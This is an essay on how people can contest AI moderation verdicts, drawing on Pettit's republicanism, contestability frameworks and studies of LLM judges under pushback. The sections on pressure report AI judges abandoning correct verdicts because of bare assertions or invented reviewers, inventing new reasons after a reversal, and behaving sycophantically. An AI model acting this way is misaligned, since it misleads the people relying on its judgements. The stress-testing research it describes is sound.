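### Why people should be able to challenge power

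In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024) equates freedom with not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) appeals to the experience of depending on other people's decisions when "you have no come-back". A user who earns her living on a platform may depend on its decisions in this way, and may start to soften her posts long before anyone removes one.

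Pettit (2006), in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, defines domination more exactly. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere with them without being forced to track their avowable interests, the interests they are ready to declare as their own. When Ulysses' sailors keep him tied to the mast, they interfere with him, but he controls the interference, so they do not dominate him.

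The word "forced" matters in Pettit's account. Suppose the AI judge happens to remove exactly the posts that users would want removed, but the company could retrain it tomorrow to please an advertiser and nobody could stop it. On Pettit's account, the company already dominates its users, however accurate the verdicts are. Even someone who judges power only by its results, and doubts that an unused power does harm, should want to know what keeps the results good.

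Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares citizens who contest decisions to the editors of a newspaper. Editors sometimes change an article, but more often writers anticipate their objections and censor themselves. The editors partly control even the articles they leave alone, because they could have stopped them. In the same way, people who can contest decisions have some power over those decisions even if they never complain.

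The possibility of challenge encourages care only partly when the judge is an AI. A moderator who expects complaints may take more care, but the prospect of a reversal doesn't make a language model more careful. It might worry the company if reversals harm it, and the company could then retrain the model or rewrite the instruction. Challenges therefore have to put pressure on the company if they are to lead to more careful verdicts.

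Pettit lists three preconditions for challenging power by argument rather than by force. People need reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, knowledge of what the decider is doing and how it claims to justify it, and forums that they trust to be impartial. He was writing about governments, which must track interests that citizens share. A private party, on his account, must track the interests of the particular person it interferes with. The private standard hardly suits a platform where the believer and the campaigner want opposite things, so the standard for governments probably fits a large platform better.

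The decider's positions must also hang together, or there is nothing to argue with. Pettit uses a puzzle about voting to show how this can fail, and it applies to a platform that lets three models vote:

| | The post criticizes only a practice | Posts that criticize only a practice should stay | This post should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | No | No |
| Model B | No | Yes | No |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
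| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel's votes are inconsistent even though each model's are consistent. The panel removes the post by two votes to one, although a majority accepts each premise of the author's argument for keeping it. Pettit concluded that a body open to challenge must be able to notice and settle such conflicts, and one of his objections to government by referendum is that it cannot do this. A platform could have the models vote only on the two premises, or send conflicts to someone who can reconsider them.

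In his account, Pettit says little about how much a person must know to mount a challenge. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) argue in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that, for AI systems that assist judges, the answer depends on why challenges are valuable. If they are valuable because they correct mistakes, a court could weigh the cost of explanations against the errors they prevent, and might not provide them in small cases. Ronald Dworkin would have objected to that calculation, because he thought people have a right to win when the law is on their side, even if society is worse off as a result. On either view, an explanation that misrepresents how the system reached its output is of little use.

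Others value challenges as a form of respect for people who can reason, or as a sign that a court treats them as equals. On these views, a hearing could be worthwhile even if it could not change the result, and a merely plausible explanation of the AI's output might be enough for a discussion. Metikoš and van Domselaar favour the equal-treatment view, partly because it takes account of litigants who lack money, time or technical knowledge. But they add that explanations must be faithful and must concern the litigant's own case, or they could become "procedural sedatives" that calm people while injustices continue. This addition is essential because a hearing that cannot change anything may be respectful but does not make a verdict contestable.

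### Three versions of one decision

To find out which evidence should overturn a verdict, Freiesleben and colleagues separate three things that people easily confuse. Their framework deals with decisions that depend on a property the decider cannot observe directly, such as whether a student cheated. In the case of the slaughter post, suppose the platform counts a post as demeaning if its senior policy panel would judge it demeaning after a full discussion. The panel cannot discuss millions of posts, so the AI judge estimates the probability that the panel would judge each one demeaning, and the platform removes any post that scores above 0.70.

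- **The correct decision** depends on the property itself. If the panel would have cleared the post, it should stay.
- **The warranted decision** depends on the true probability given the recorded features of the post. If the panel would condemn 65 percent of posts with these features, the platform should keep them, because 0.65 is below 0.70.
- **The actual decision** depends on the model's estimate, from whatever data it received. The judge scores the post at 0.74, so the platform removes it.

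The first two can differ even when no one has made a mistake. If the panel would condemn 80 percent of posts like this one, removal is warranted, but this post may still be among the other 20 percent. The platform accepts some errors of this kind when it sets a threshold.

Freiesleben and colleagues then rank the complaints a person might be able to prove:

| Level | What is wrong | In the invented case |
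|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision is not the correct one | The panel would have cleared the post |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision is not the warranted one | The true probability is 0.65 |
| Somewhere contestable | A similar case gets an unwarranted decision | The judge wrongly keeps a slightly milder post |
| Somewhere inaccurate | A similar case gets a wrong estimate | A similar post scores 0.90 when it should score 0.80 |

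The two lower levels are of little help to the author, because almost every model makes some mistakes near any given case. "Normatively" is slightly misleading here, since it refers to the decider's own aims, whether or not they are good.

### Why common explanations find only nearby errors

Many researchers hoped that standard tools for explaining models would help people contest decisions by letting them point out where an explanation clashes with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even when common sense is right, such a clash usually proves only one of the two lower levels.

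**Counterfactual explanations** identify a similar case that would have received a different decision. In one example, a model trained on German credit data rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. A larger loan should not be easier to get. But if both requests deserve the same answer, the mistake could be the acceptance at 1,382, and the rejection would stand. Likewise, if the AI judge would have kept the post with "harsh" in place of "cruel", the platform could restore consistency by removing both versions.

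**LIME** makes small changes to a case, records how the model's estimate changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each feature a weight. For the same applicant, it gave the loan amount a positive weight, which also conflicts with common sense. But a model can still make the right decision when it is wrong about the direction of an effect. In a simplified example from the paper, the true probability is 0.60 and the model's estimate is 0.80, and the estimate falls where it should rise. The decision is still warranted because both values are above the threshold of 0.50.

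**Anchors** are small sets of conditions that almost always produce the same decision in similar cases, such as a poor bank balance and a loan of more than 31 months. Someone might object that good savings are reason enough to approve a long loan. If so, the model is wrong about some applicants who meet these conditions and have good savings, but the person complaining may not be one of them.

This last argument has an exception that matters for value verdicts. If the author can show that an accepted rule covers her own post, she has shown more than an error in a nearby case. Suppose the platform's guidelines say that accurate quotations from scripture never count as demeaning, and her post is an accurate quotation. Then the removal is wrong by the platform's own standard, and she can show this by citing the rule, without a technical explanation of the model.

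### Evidence that reaches the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear directly on the case. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the platform trains three more models the same way on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting point. They perform as well as the original but score the slaughter post at 0.62, 0.66 and 0.71, so two would keep it and one would remove it.

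If removal is warranted, two of the three are wrong, and if it isn't, one is. Either way, the estimated chance that a model trained like this gets the post wrong is at least

min(1/3, 2/3) = 1/3.

The calculation is attractive mainly because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the same reason, it can't be used to tell which side is right, and the bound can never exceed one half. If all the models agreed, the bound would be zero, even if they shared a mistake. Three models is also a very small sample. Still, the author could fairly complain that her post was removed because of a random starting point. That may be a better reason to have someone review the post than to restore it automatically.

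Wrong inputs are simpler to challenge. Perhaps the author wrote in Turkish, and a machine translation turned "a cruel rite" into "cruel people". With the correct text, the judge's estimate falls to 0.58. The platform can hardly call the judge unreliable, since it used the same judge to remove the post. To discover the mistake, the author must be able to see what the judge received and run the judge on a corrected version. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people this kind of access, with a limit on the number of queries.

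The third kind is evidence that the decider never considered. The AI judge may have seen only one post from a thread in which the author also defended the believers against a politician who wanted to deport them. Or a student accused of cheating could produce her handwritten notes. In such cases, the recorded features may justify the decision while everything now known does not. The burden shifts to the person complaining to explain why the new evidence matters.

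Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that ideal models make no more mistakes on average when they use more evidence. The proof holds in general only for a threshold of 0.50, where both kinds of mistake count equally. If 100 posts look alike to the judge and 72 of them are demeaning, a judge with a threshold of 0.70 removes them all and makes 28 mistakes. New evidence then divides the posts into two groups of 50, with 38 demeaning posts in one and 34 in the other. The judge still removes the first group, making 12 mistakes, but now keeps the second, making 34, so the total rises from 28 to 46.

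The evidence was still worth having. A threshold of 0.70 suits a platform that considers a wrongful removal 7/3 times as bad as a wrongly kept post. If a wrongful removal counts for 7 points and a wrongly kept post for 3, the evidence lowers the total from 196 to 186. The conclusion that deciders should listen to new evidence therefore holds, as long as they weigh mistakes by the values built into their own threshold.

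All this would burden companies, which would have to train extra models, reveal some of how they work, and read what people send them. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decider cannot bear this burden, perhaps it should not automate the decision. They also argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to much of this evidence.

### When the norm is what people dispute

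Everything so far holds the decider to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes never reach a court and a decider is most likely to concede to objections based on principles it already accepts. They acknowledge that people can also object to the principles themselves. A student might admit to using AI in an exam and argue that schools should not punish it.

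The approach covers most of what matters to a bank, since borrowers eventually repay or default, but the slaughter post has no such outcome to check against. The invented case avoided this problem by defining "demeaning" as whatever the policy panel would call demeaning, which turned a question of value into a prediction about a few employees. An AI judge could predict the panel perfectly without answering the author's objection, because she thinks the panel is wrong about the difference between a practice and its followers.

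Disagreement among models also means something different on questions of value. If two equally good models differ about whether a borrower will repay, one will turn out to have been closer. If they differ about the slaughter post, both may be weighing free criticism against respect for believers in reasonable ways, so their disagreement is not evidence of error. It does show that the platform, perhaps without noticing, let an arbitrary detail of training determine how those values were weighed.

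### Four targets of a challenge

A person can dispute the facts of a case, how the rule was applied, the rule itself, or the decider's authority. Each kind of challenge requires different information, and a forum that can handle one may be useless for another.

| Target | What the author might say | What she needs to know | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | "The judge read a bad translation." | The text and data that the judge received | Anyone who can check the record and have the case decided again |
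| Application | "I criticized a practice, not its followers." | The full rule, every ground for removal, and decisions on similar posts | A reviewer who may read the rule differently and reverse the verdict |
| Rule | "Platforms should allow harsh criticism of sacred practices." | The purpose of the rule, the alternatives, and whom each would affect | A body that can change the rule and hears believers as well as campaigners |
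| Authority | "This company should not settle the matter for everyone." | Who chose and trained the judge, by what right, and who can stop them | A body whose power does not come from the company, such as a court or legislature |

The evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend helps mainly with the first two. A corrected translation can settle a dispute about facts, and similar posts that the platform kept can support an argument about how the rule was applied. Neither would help someone who understands the rule but thinks it is unjust.

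Platforms can easily answer the wrong challenge. If the author writes that the rule should not protect practices, and the platform replies that it has rechecked her post and confirmed the violation, it has answered a claim she never made, that the rule was misapplied. The reviewer may have been conscientious but had no power to change the rule.

She also shouldn't be able to change the rule through a private complaint. Correcting a fact usually affects one post, but changing a rule affects everyone, including believers who have relied on it. They should have a chance to reply before the platform changes it. A challenge to a rule is therefore more like a public consultation or a vote than a second reading of one post.

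Challenges to a decider's authority raise a further problem, because a decider that rules on its own right to decide is judging its own case. The philosopher Christopher McMahon argued that Pettit's theory leaves no room for such challenges in many disputes. As Pettit reports the argument, when reasonable people disagree about what their shared interests require, the ruling of a proper procedure determines what counts as arbitrary, so nobody can then say that the outcome dominates them.

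Pettit answers that a ruling cannot bring a power under control, because whether it is under control is a question of fact. He accepts that when several policies serve people's shared interests equally well, a procedure can choose among them, provided that the procedure is itself responsive to those interests. On this view, the post's author might have to accept a rule against harsh criticism of sacred practices if users had a fair way of choosing it. But if the company chose the rule alone and can change it at will, she can still object to the company's power, even if it applied the rule correctly to her post.

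## Does an AI judge yield to arguments or to pressure?

Suppose the AI judge itself reads the author's challenge. She writes that she criticized a practice and not the people who follow it, and the judge restores her post. But it might also have restored the post if she had merely insisted that the removal was wrong, or claimed to be a professor of religious studies. In that case, a believer could get the post removed again by insisting that the removal was right.

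A judge that people can question should change its verdict when given a good reason and keep it otherwise. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) draws this standard from what lawyers expect of human judges. A party has not had a fair hearing if nothing it says could persuade the judge, but a judge who always agrees with the last or the more skilful speaker has left the decision to the advocates.

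A platform can easily protect an AI judge from pressure by not letting anyone reply to it, but then nobody can correct it with an argument either. According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, most AI judges classify a case once and probably never receive a reply.

### Why the number of reversals says little

Take 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right, and suppose that someone challenges all of them. Four invented judges respond as follows:

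| | Errors fixed | Right verdicts spoiled | Reversals | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 | 24 | 30 | 62 |
| Judge B | 10 | 2 | 12 | 88 |
| Judge C | 2 | 10 | 12 | 72 |
| Judge D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Judge A reversed 30 percent of its right verdicts and 30 percent of its wrong ones, so its reversal rate did not depend on whether it had been right. Judge B reversed half of its wrong verdicts and very few of its right ones. Judge C had the same overall reversal rate as Judge B but ended up with 16 fewer right verdicts. Judge D never reversed a verdict, and it ended up with more right verdicts than Judges A and C.

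Let *a* be the share of verdicts that are right before the challenge, *w* the share of wrong verdicts that the judge reverses, and *c* the share of right verdicts that it reverses. With two possible verdicts, challenges improve accuracy only if

(1 − a) × w > a × c.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends checking a break-even condition before calling pushback harmful. If 80 percent of a judge's verdicts are right, pushback improves accuracy only when the judge reverses its wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which it reverses its right ones.

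The condition also depends on who complains. If most complaints come from people with a real grievance, perhaps half of the challenged verdicts are wrong, and the judge only needs to be somewhat more likely to reverse a wrong verdict than a right one. On a platform where anyone can complain for free and have a chatbot write the complaint, the challenged verdicts may be nearly as accurate as the rest.

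### Nine models under pressure

Meta's researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 judging tasks. The models judged whether a text was harmful, toxic or written by AI, or whether a response to a political question was a hedge or a refusal. They either chose between two verdicts or gave a score from 1 to 5. On the scored tasks, a shift of about two points counted as a change.

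The researchers first repeated each case with trivial variations, which changed 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, depending on the model. They then applied fixed kinds of pressure for up to ten rounds: doubt, a counterargument, a supposed expert's opinion, or a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Finally, they had another AI write replies tailored to the judge's last response.

In the headline results, verdicts changed 25 to 71 percent of the time under fixed pushback and 62 to 91 percent against the adaptive persuader. Both ranges seem to reflect differences between tasks rather than between models. The fixed-pushback range matches the results for the three invented reviewers on two-way verdicts. Expressing doubt alone changed 10 to 45 percent of verdicts, and on some tasks a counterargument changed only 2 or 3 percent.

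The second range appears to count a verdict as changed if any of three AI persuaders changed it. By the tenth round, the average was closer to half. Counting any success is still reasonable for some purposes, because a determined complainant can try more than one chatbot.

The researchers had also deliberately picked borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, fixed pressure changed 12 to 20 percent of verdicts, compared with 18 to 29 percent on the borderline sample. The adaptive persuader changed about 70 percent on both.

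On the datasets with labels, most changes of verdict moved away from the correct label (56 to 63 percent under fixed pressure and 70 percent under the adaptive persuader). Significantly more than half of the changes moved toward the correct label in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure.

The judges may still have responded to the arguments. If a judge starts with 75 percent of its verdicts right and reverses them at random, 75 percent of its reversals will be harmful. If only 60 percent are harmful, it must have reversed wrong verdicts at twice the rate of right ones. The models may therefore have had some ability to tell their right verdicts from their wrong ones, but too little for the challenges to improve their accuracy.

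How consistently a model judged a repeated case was a poor guide to how well it resisted pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts when the researchers only repeated the case, about 2 percent, but it changed 44 percent under sustained pressure, the fourth-highest rate. A platform that checks only whether its judge gives the same answer twice would miss this susceptibility to pressure.

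Two further results suggest that the judges were responding to something other than reasons. When they changed a two-way verdict, they tended to move to the stricter answer, but on the five-point scale they tended to become more lenient. Whether pressure got a text condemned or cleared therefore depended partly on the answer format. The claim about three reviewers also worked better when the researchers repeated it than when they alternated it with other tactics.

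Yielding to such a claim is sometimes reasonable. If three careful reviewers had read the slaughter post and disagreed with its removal, a sensible moderator would think again. But these reviewers were invented, and the AI judge had no way to find out. A human judge could ask who they were, or refuse to consider the opinions of people who had not come to court.

### Where nobody can say that a change was for the worse

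The tasks about political answers have no correct labels, so Meta's researchers left them out when they counted harmful changes. In these tasks, the claim about three reviewers changed 54 percent of the two-way verdicts on hedging and 69 percent of those on refusal. The verdicts were therefore unstable, but nobody can say whether the new ones were worse.

Even a label for toxic or harmful text records somebody's judgement. In one safety dataset, the three reviewers changed 37 percent of two-way verdicts on cases where the human annotators had disagreed, compared with 27 percent where the annotators had been unanimous. Similarly, the less the nine model judges agreed before any pressure, the more easily they changed their verdicts afterwards.

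*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) likewise found that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones. That may be reasonable, because a judge should be less firm about a close question than a clear one. But it also means that pressure can probably change verdicts on questions of value more easily than most others, and mistaken changes to these verdicts are the hardest to prove.

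A platform can still test part of the standard without labels. Suppose it takes 100 removed posts and, for each, sends the AI judge an argument that bears on the rule, such as that the post only quotes a text the guidelines allow. The judge restores 70. The platform then starts again with the same posts and sends a message of equal length that only asserts the sender's expertise. The judge restores 40. The comparison suggests that the argument itself accounts for about 30 of the 70 restorations, so the first result alone would overstate how responsive the judge is to arguments.

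### The same argument in a different setting

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested some of these influences separately. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models, pick the better of two answers to each of 100 prompts. When the researchers repeated the question, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and when they asked neutrally for a second look, none did. But when they argued for the answer the judge had rejected, it reversed its verdict 49 percent of the time. The judges reversed most often, 74 percent of the time, when told that experts disagreed.

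For most of the pairs, a verdict counted as right if it matched human preferences. By that standard, 68 percent of the judges' initial verdicts were right. The judges reversed 54 percent of their wrong verdicts and 45 percent of their right ones, so 64 percent of the reversals replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. To break even, they would have had to reverse wrong verdicts at more than twice the rate of right ones.

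In this test the message always opposed the first verdict. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second, balanced test, in which they chose the answer the message would favour without regard to the first verdict, so roughly half of the messages agreed with the judge. The reversal rate fell to 19.4 percent. The judges chose the favoured answer slightly less often than after a neutral request, 49.4 percent of the time compared with 51.3, so about half of the reversals must have gone against the favoured answer. The judges seem to have treated even agreement as a sign that they had made a mistake.

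When the judges reversed a verdict, their new reasons shared little with the old ones, with an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign that the judges made up reasons to fit the new verdict. They may be right, but the low overlap is weak evidence, because a judge that had found a real error would also need new reasons. A better test would be whether the new reasons identify what was wrong with the old ones.

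In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) showed eight models the same arguments in two settings. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and used cases where another model had reached a different answer. In one setting, a user replied to the model's first answer with the other model's full reasoning. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and picked one. On average, models adopted the competing answer 56 percent of the time in conversation and 44 percent of the time side by side. Every model except GPT-4o mini adopted it more often in conversation.

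A confident assertion in conversation, with no reasoning, worked 85 percent of the time. The wording may explain part of this, since the full arguments came with a request to weigh both sides and the assertion did not. Among the full arguments, better ones succeeded more often.

Kim and Khashabi made about half of the original answers wrong, and in that mix every kind of challenge improved accuracy. The picture changes if one applies their average rates to 100 verdicts of which 80 are right:

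| Challenge | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Right at the end, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 56% | 31% | 66 |
| Full argument in conversation | 66% | 45% | 57 |
| Bare assertion in conversation | 93% | 76% | 38 |

The last column is a rough projection, because the rates come from questions hard enough for models to disagree on. But it shows how the same behaviour can make a poor judge better and a good judge much worse.

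### Advocates before an AI court

In a courtroom, two advocates argue for opposite sides, so a judge cannot please both by giving way. Suttle and Lillis recreated this with 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one human judge had dissented in each appeal, so the right answer was open to dispute. Four AI advocates of different ability wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty set-ups of AI judges then read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner.

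Because the advocates were assigned sides at random, each should win half the time if only the facts and the law matter. The stronger advocates won about 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won 63 to 91 percent of the time. For the large commercial models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the range was 66 to 79 percent.

Some of this influence may be legitimate, since a better advocate can find a better legal argument. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Those advocates did only slightly better against copies of themselves without the summary, so legal content probably mattered somewhat.

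Two law graduates also judged which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. So the AI judges responded to something that these readers didn't consider important.

The models were also influenced by the order of the two parties and their arguments, which no lawyer would accept as a reason. Swapping the order changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials. The large commercial models were at the lower end, with 11 to 18 percent, but that is still high.

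A judge can also look steady because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. With minimal reasoning, the small model GPT-5 nano was the least affected by which advocate argued, so it would rank first among the judges for resistance to advocates. But it changed its verdict in 58 percent of trials when the order changed. When it was given only arguments against its first verdict, it changed that verdict about four times out of five.

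Claude Sonnet 4.5 yielded to one-sided arguments more often when it could see its earlier verdict. When the researchers gave it the facts and an argument against that verdict, without mentioning the verdict itself, it switched 11 to 18 percent of the time. When they showed it the verdict first and then had a user make the same argument, it switched 55 to 66 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 did the opposite and switched less often once it had seen its own verdict. Neither response is desirable, since having already given a verdict doesn't make it right or wrong.

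Suttle and Lillis say that how much a justice system should let good advocates influence outcomes is a political question, especially when some people cannot argue well for themselves. They do not think there is a correct amount of persuadability. If the author of the slaughter post writes for a living and the next person whose post the judge removes struggles with the language, an AI judge that rewards fluency is more likely to restore the first post, even when both people have equally good grounds.

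### Newer models and possible remedies

Several more capable models have appeared since these experiments, and the best are much less likely to give in to pressure when a question has a clear answer. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested whether models would confirm correct solutions in statics, the engineering of forces in structures at rest, while someone wrongly disputed them. Gemini 4 Argon did so in 98.5 percent of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 96.5 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5 percent.

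The older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 70.5 percent, although it had been among the steadiest judges in Meta's study. A judge's record on one kind of case may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles another. The figures also measure only half of the standard, because a model could score perfectly by never admitting a mistake.

Newer models still often give way in open conversation. *FIGS* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, over several turns. Eight recent models failed in 26 to 64 percent of conversations. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27 to 3 percent, but it also raised the share of cases in which the model was cold where warmth was appropriate from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. Coldness matters less in a judge than in a companion, but a judge that overcorrects might dismiss good objections too.

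Other tests of instructions had similar results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model told to act as an objective assistant ended with 82 percent of its answers correct after users pressed it, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tried five instructions on ten judges that assess text together with images. The two most effective instructions, to decide conservatively and to answer the question themselves before judging, helped the judges reject wrong answers that came with convincing explanations. The effect varied a lot between judges, so a platform would have to test the instructions on its own model.

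Time to reason seems to help a model both resist pressure and accept good arguments. *Room to Reconsider* found that when a model cannot finish its reasoning, its rates of wrongly giving in and rightly correcting itself rise and fall together. With enough room to reason, the two rates stop moving together and correction becomes the larger effect. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that written reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones.

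This may help explain Meta's results. The researchers had switched reasoning off for the OpenAI and Claude models, and the three judges that used it were the steadiest. Grok 4.1 kept 81 percent of its verdicts with reasoning and 65 percent without. A platform that turns reasoning off to save money may make its judge more likely to yield to pressure.

Developers could also train for the standard directly. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes three kinds of training examples, which reward a model for answering correctly at first, resisting a misleading challenge and accepting a sound one. This design is sensible for questions with known answers. For the slaughter post, someone would first have to decide whether "I criticized only a practice" is a sound challenge, and the training would then teach the AI judge to hold that person's view firmly.

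Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that the platform could avoid this problem by showing a fresh copy of the model the author's argument and the original reasons side by side, instead of letting her argue with the judge that ruled against her. Dutta and Moharir proposed, but did not test, requiring a judge to identify a specific error before changing a verdict. The author and the believer could then at least check whether the error was real, though a fluent model may be able to find an "error" in almost anything.

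### How steady human judges are

Neither Meta's researchers nor Suttle and Lillis tested human judges in the same way, and both acknowledge this limitation. Studies of people under other conditions give a rough idea of how much similar influences affect them.

Lawyers clearly affect the outcomes of cases. Philadelphia assigned one in five poor murder defendants to its public defenders, in effect at random, and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), James Anderson and Paul Heaton found that the public defenders' clients were 19 percent less likely to be convicted of murder and 62 percent less likely to receive a life sentence. But these lawyers also investigated the cases and negotiated pleas, so the figures can't be compared with the success of a 300-word argument.

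Legal professionals can also be influenced by a sentencing demand that carries no information. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice to set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. Those who rolled a total of nine gave sentences of nearly eight months on average, and those who rolled three gave about five.

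Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the classic comparison for invented majorities. Students compared the lengths of lines after a group of actors had unanimously given a wrong answer, and they followed the group in about 37 percent of their answers. On their own, they almost never made a mistake. However, the students were not judges, and the people who disagreed with them were in the same room.

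None of these studies shows how often a human judge would abandon a verdict because someone kept objecting. Courts seldom let a party keep objecting to the same judge. A party may not speak to the judge in private, the other side can reply, argument ends at a set time, and further objections usually go to a different court. These rules may explain much of human judges' steadiness, and a platform could copy most of them.

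Unlike a court, an AI judge can be tested in private. Someone with access to the model behind it could try a hundred versions of a complaint and send only the one that worked. The model could even write them. In Meta's study, challenges written by Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70 percent of its own verdicts and 47 percent of those by other companies' models. But Grok 4.1 with reasoning changed only 19 percent of its own. The author needs some access to the judge to discover a bad translation, but without the limit on queries that Freiesleben and colleagues recommended, she could use that access to keep rewording her complaint until it succeeded.

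## Appeals: who reviews an AI verdict, and how well

When a court has heard enough from a party, it tells her to take further objections to a higher court. Similarly, if the platform stops the person who wrote the slaughter post from arguing endlessly with the AI judge, it needs to give her somewhere to appeal.

### The parts of an appeal

An appeal requires notice as well as a second reader, so that the author learns of the verdict against her and how to challenge it. The reviewer needs a record of what the AI judge received and did. Somebody must also decide whether the reviewer judges the case afresh or defers to the first verdict, how independent he is, whether he can restore the post himself, and how a reversal affects later cases. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives a similar list for what he calls a credible second look, adding published timelines and remedies that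 correct the rule as well as the outcome.

A deferential reviewer asks whether a reasonable judge could have reached the first verdict, while a fresh reviewer asks which verdict is right. The choice matters a lot for questions of value. If reasonable people can disagree about whether free criticism outweighs believers' standing, a deferential reviewer will uphold the removal of the post, and would also have upheld a decision to keep it. Courts usually defer because the trial judge saw the witnesses or an agency has expertise they lack. An AI judge that read the same text as the reviewer has no such advantage, so deferring to it is hard to defend except as a way to save time or keep verdicts consistent.

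A reversal also matters more to other people when an AI made the first decision. If the AI judge misread this post, it has probably misread others like it. The platform can find those posts and reopen their cases, even if the authors never complained, which few courts could do. If it restores only this post, it rewards people for complaining and leaves the same mistake uncorrected for everyone else.

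### What the reviewer needs to see

Brandes calls the record of a decision sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the outcome, see the limits of what the outcome means, work through the decision again, and challenge it. For the slaughter post, the record would include the text exactly as the model received it, any surrounding thread, the version of the rule then in force, the full instruction, the model version, its output, and the name of anyone who looked at the case.

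It is easy to forget how little a verdict covered. The platform may count the removal as a strike against the author's account, and a later moderator may take the strike as a finding that she hates believers. A good record would state that the verdict concerned one sentence in one post.

Repeating the decision may be impossible if the company has since retired the model. Brandes accepts a record that includes this fact and the reason for it, because readers are better off knowing that a judgment can't be repeated than wrongly assuming it can.

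He also takes a rule from American administrative law, where courts judge an agency by the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. The rule seems even more useful for AI judges, since a language model can write a new justification for an old verdict in seconds. Without the rule, the author could refute the reason in her notice and then receive a different one.

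Platforms' public records in the EU leave out much of this. Brandes listed ten questions a record should answer and checked them against the format platforms use to report removals to the EU's public database. The format covers four fully and two partly. It has no place to state why the matter was open to dispute, what the outcome depends on, whether anyone can work through the decision again, or how to challenge it. In his sample of 25 real entries, free text touched on these four points only twice.

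A complete record can still be false, and it will then pass every automatic check that Brandes describes. He cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers adjusting or falsifying the content of records. A reviewer should therefore be able to run the AI judge again, or compare the record with logs that the moderation team cannot edit.

### The same model, another model or a person

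The cheapest reviewer is a fresh copy of the same AI judge. It can correct a bad translation if the author supplies the right text, and it may change a verdict that could easily have gone either way. Unlike a moderator checking his own work, it has no memory of the first verdict and no reputation to protect. But it will share any consistent bias in the model, such as being stricter about one religion. Meta's researchers found that merely repeating a case seldom changes the verdict, so an author who adds nothing new will nearly always lose. An author who adds an argument may win because the model changes its answer under pressure.

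A different model may not have the first one's faults. Suppose that 1,000 authors appeal and that the senior policy panel, if it had time, would restore 200 of their posts. The second model is as good as the first on these posts, so it also gets 200 of them wrong. How much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes:

| | Mistakes unrelated | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
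| Wrongful removals that the second model would reverse | 160 | 100 |
| Correct removals that it would reverse | 160 | 100 |
| Disagreements between the models | 320 | 200 |
| Wrongful removals that neither model notices | 40 | 100 |

If the second model's decision is final, 200 posts end up wrongly decided in both columns, as many as before the appeals. The platform wrongly removes fewer posts but wrongly keeps more, which is an improvement only if it considers wrongful removals worse.

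The second model is more useful for flagging cases for human review. If the platform sends every disagreement between the models to a person who judges as the panel would, she corrects 160 mistakes when the models' mistakes are unrelated. When the models share half their mistakes, she corrects only 100, because the models agree on the other 100 and those cases never reach her.

Models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, well above chance. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These questions had known answers, so the errors could be identified. On the slaughter post, two models that learned from similar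 text might share an assumption about religion that nobody would think to call an error.

A second model's judgements may also differ from experts'. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, AI graders often marked answers in the Polish exam differently from the official examiners. Those models are now old, but a platform would still need to compare its second model's judgements with people's before relying on it.

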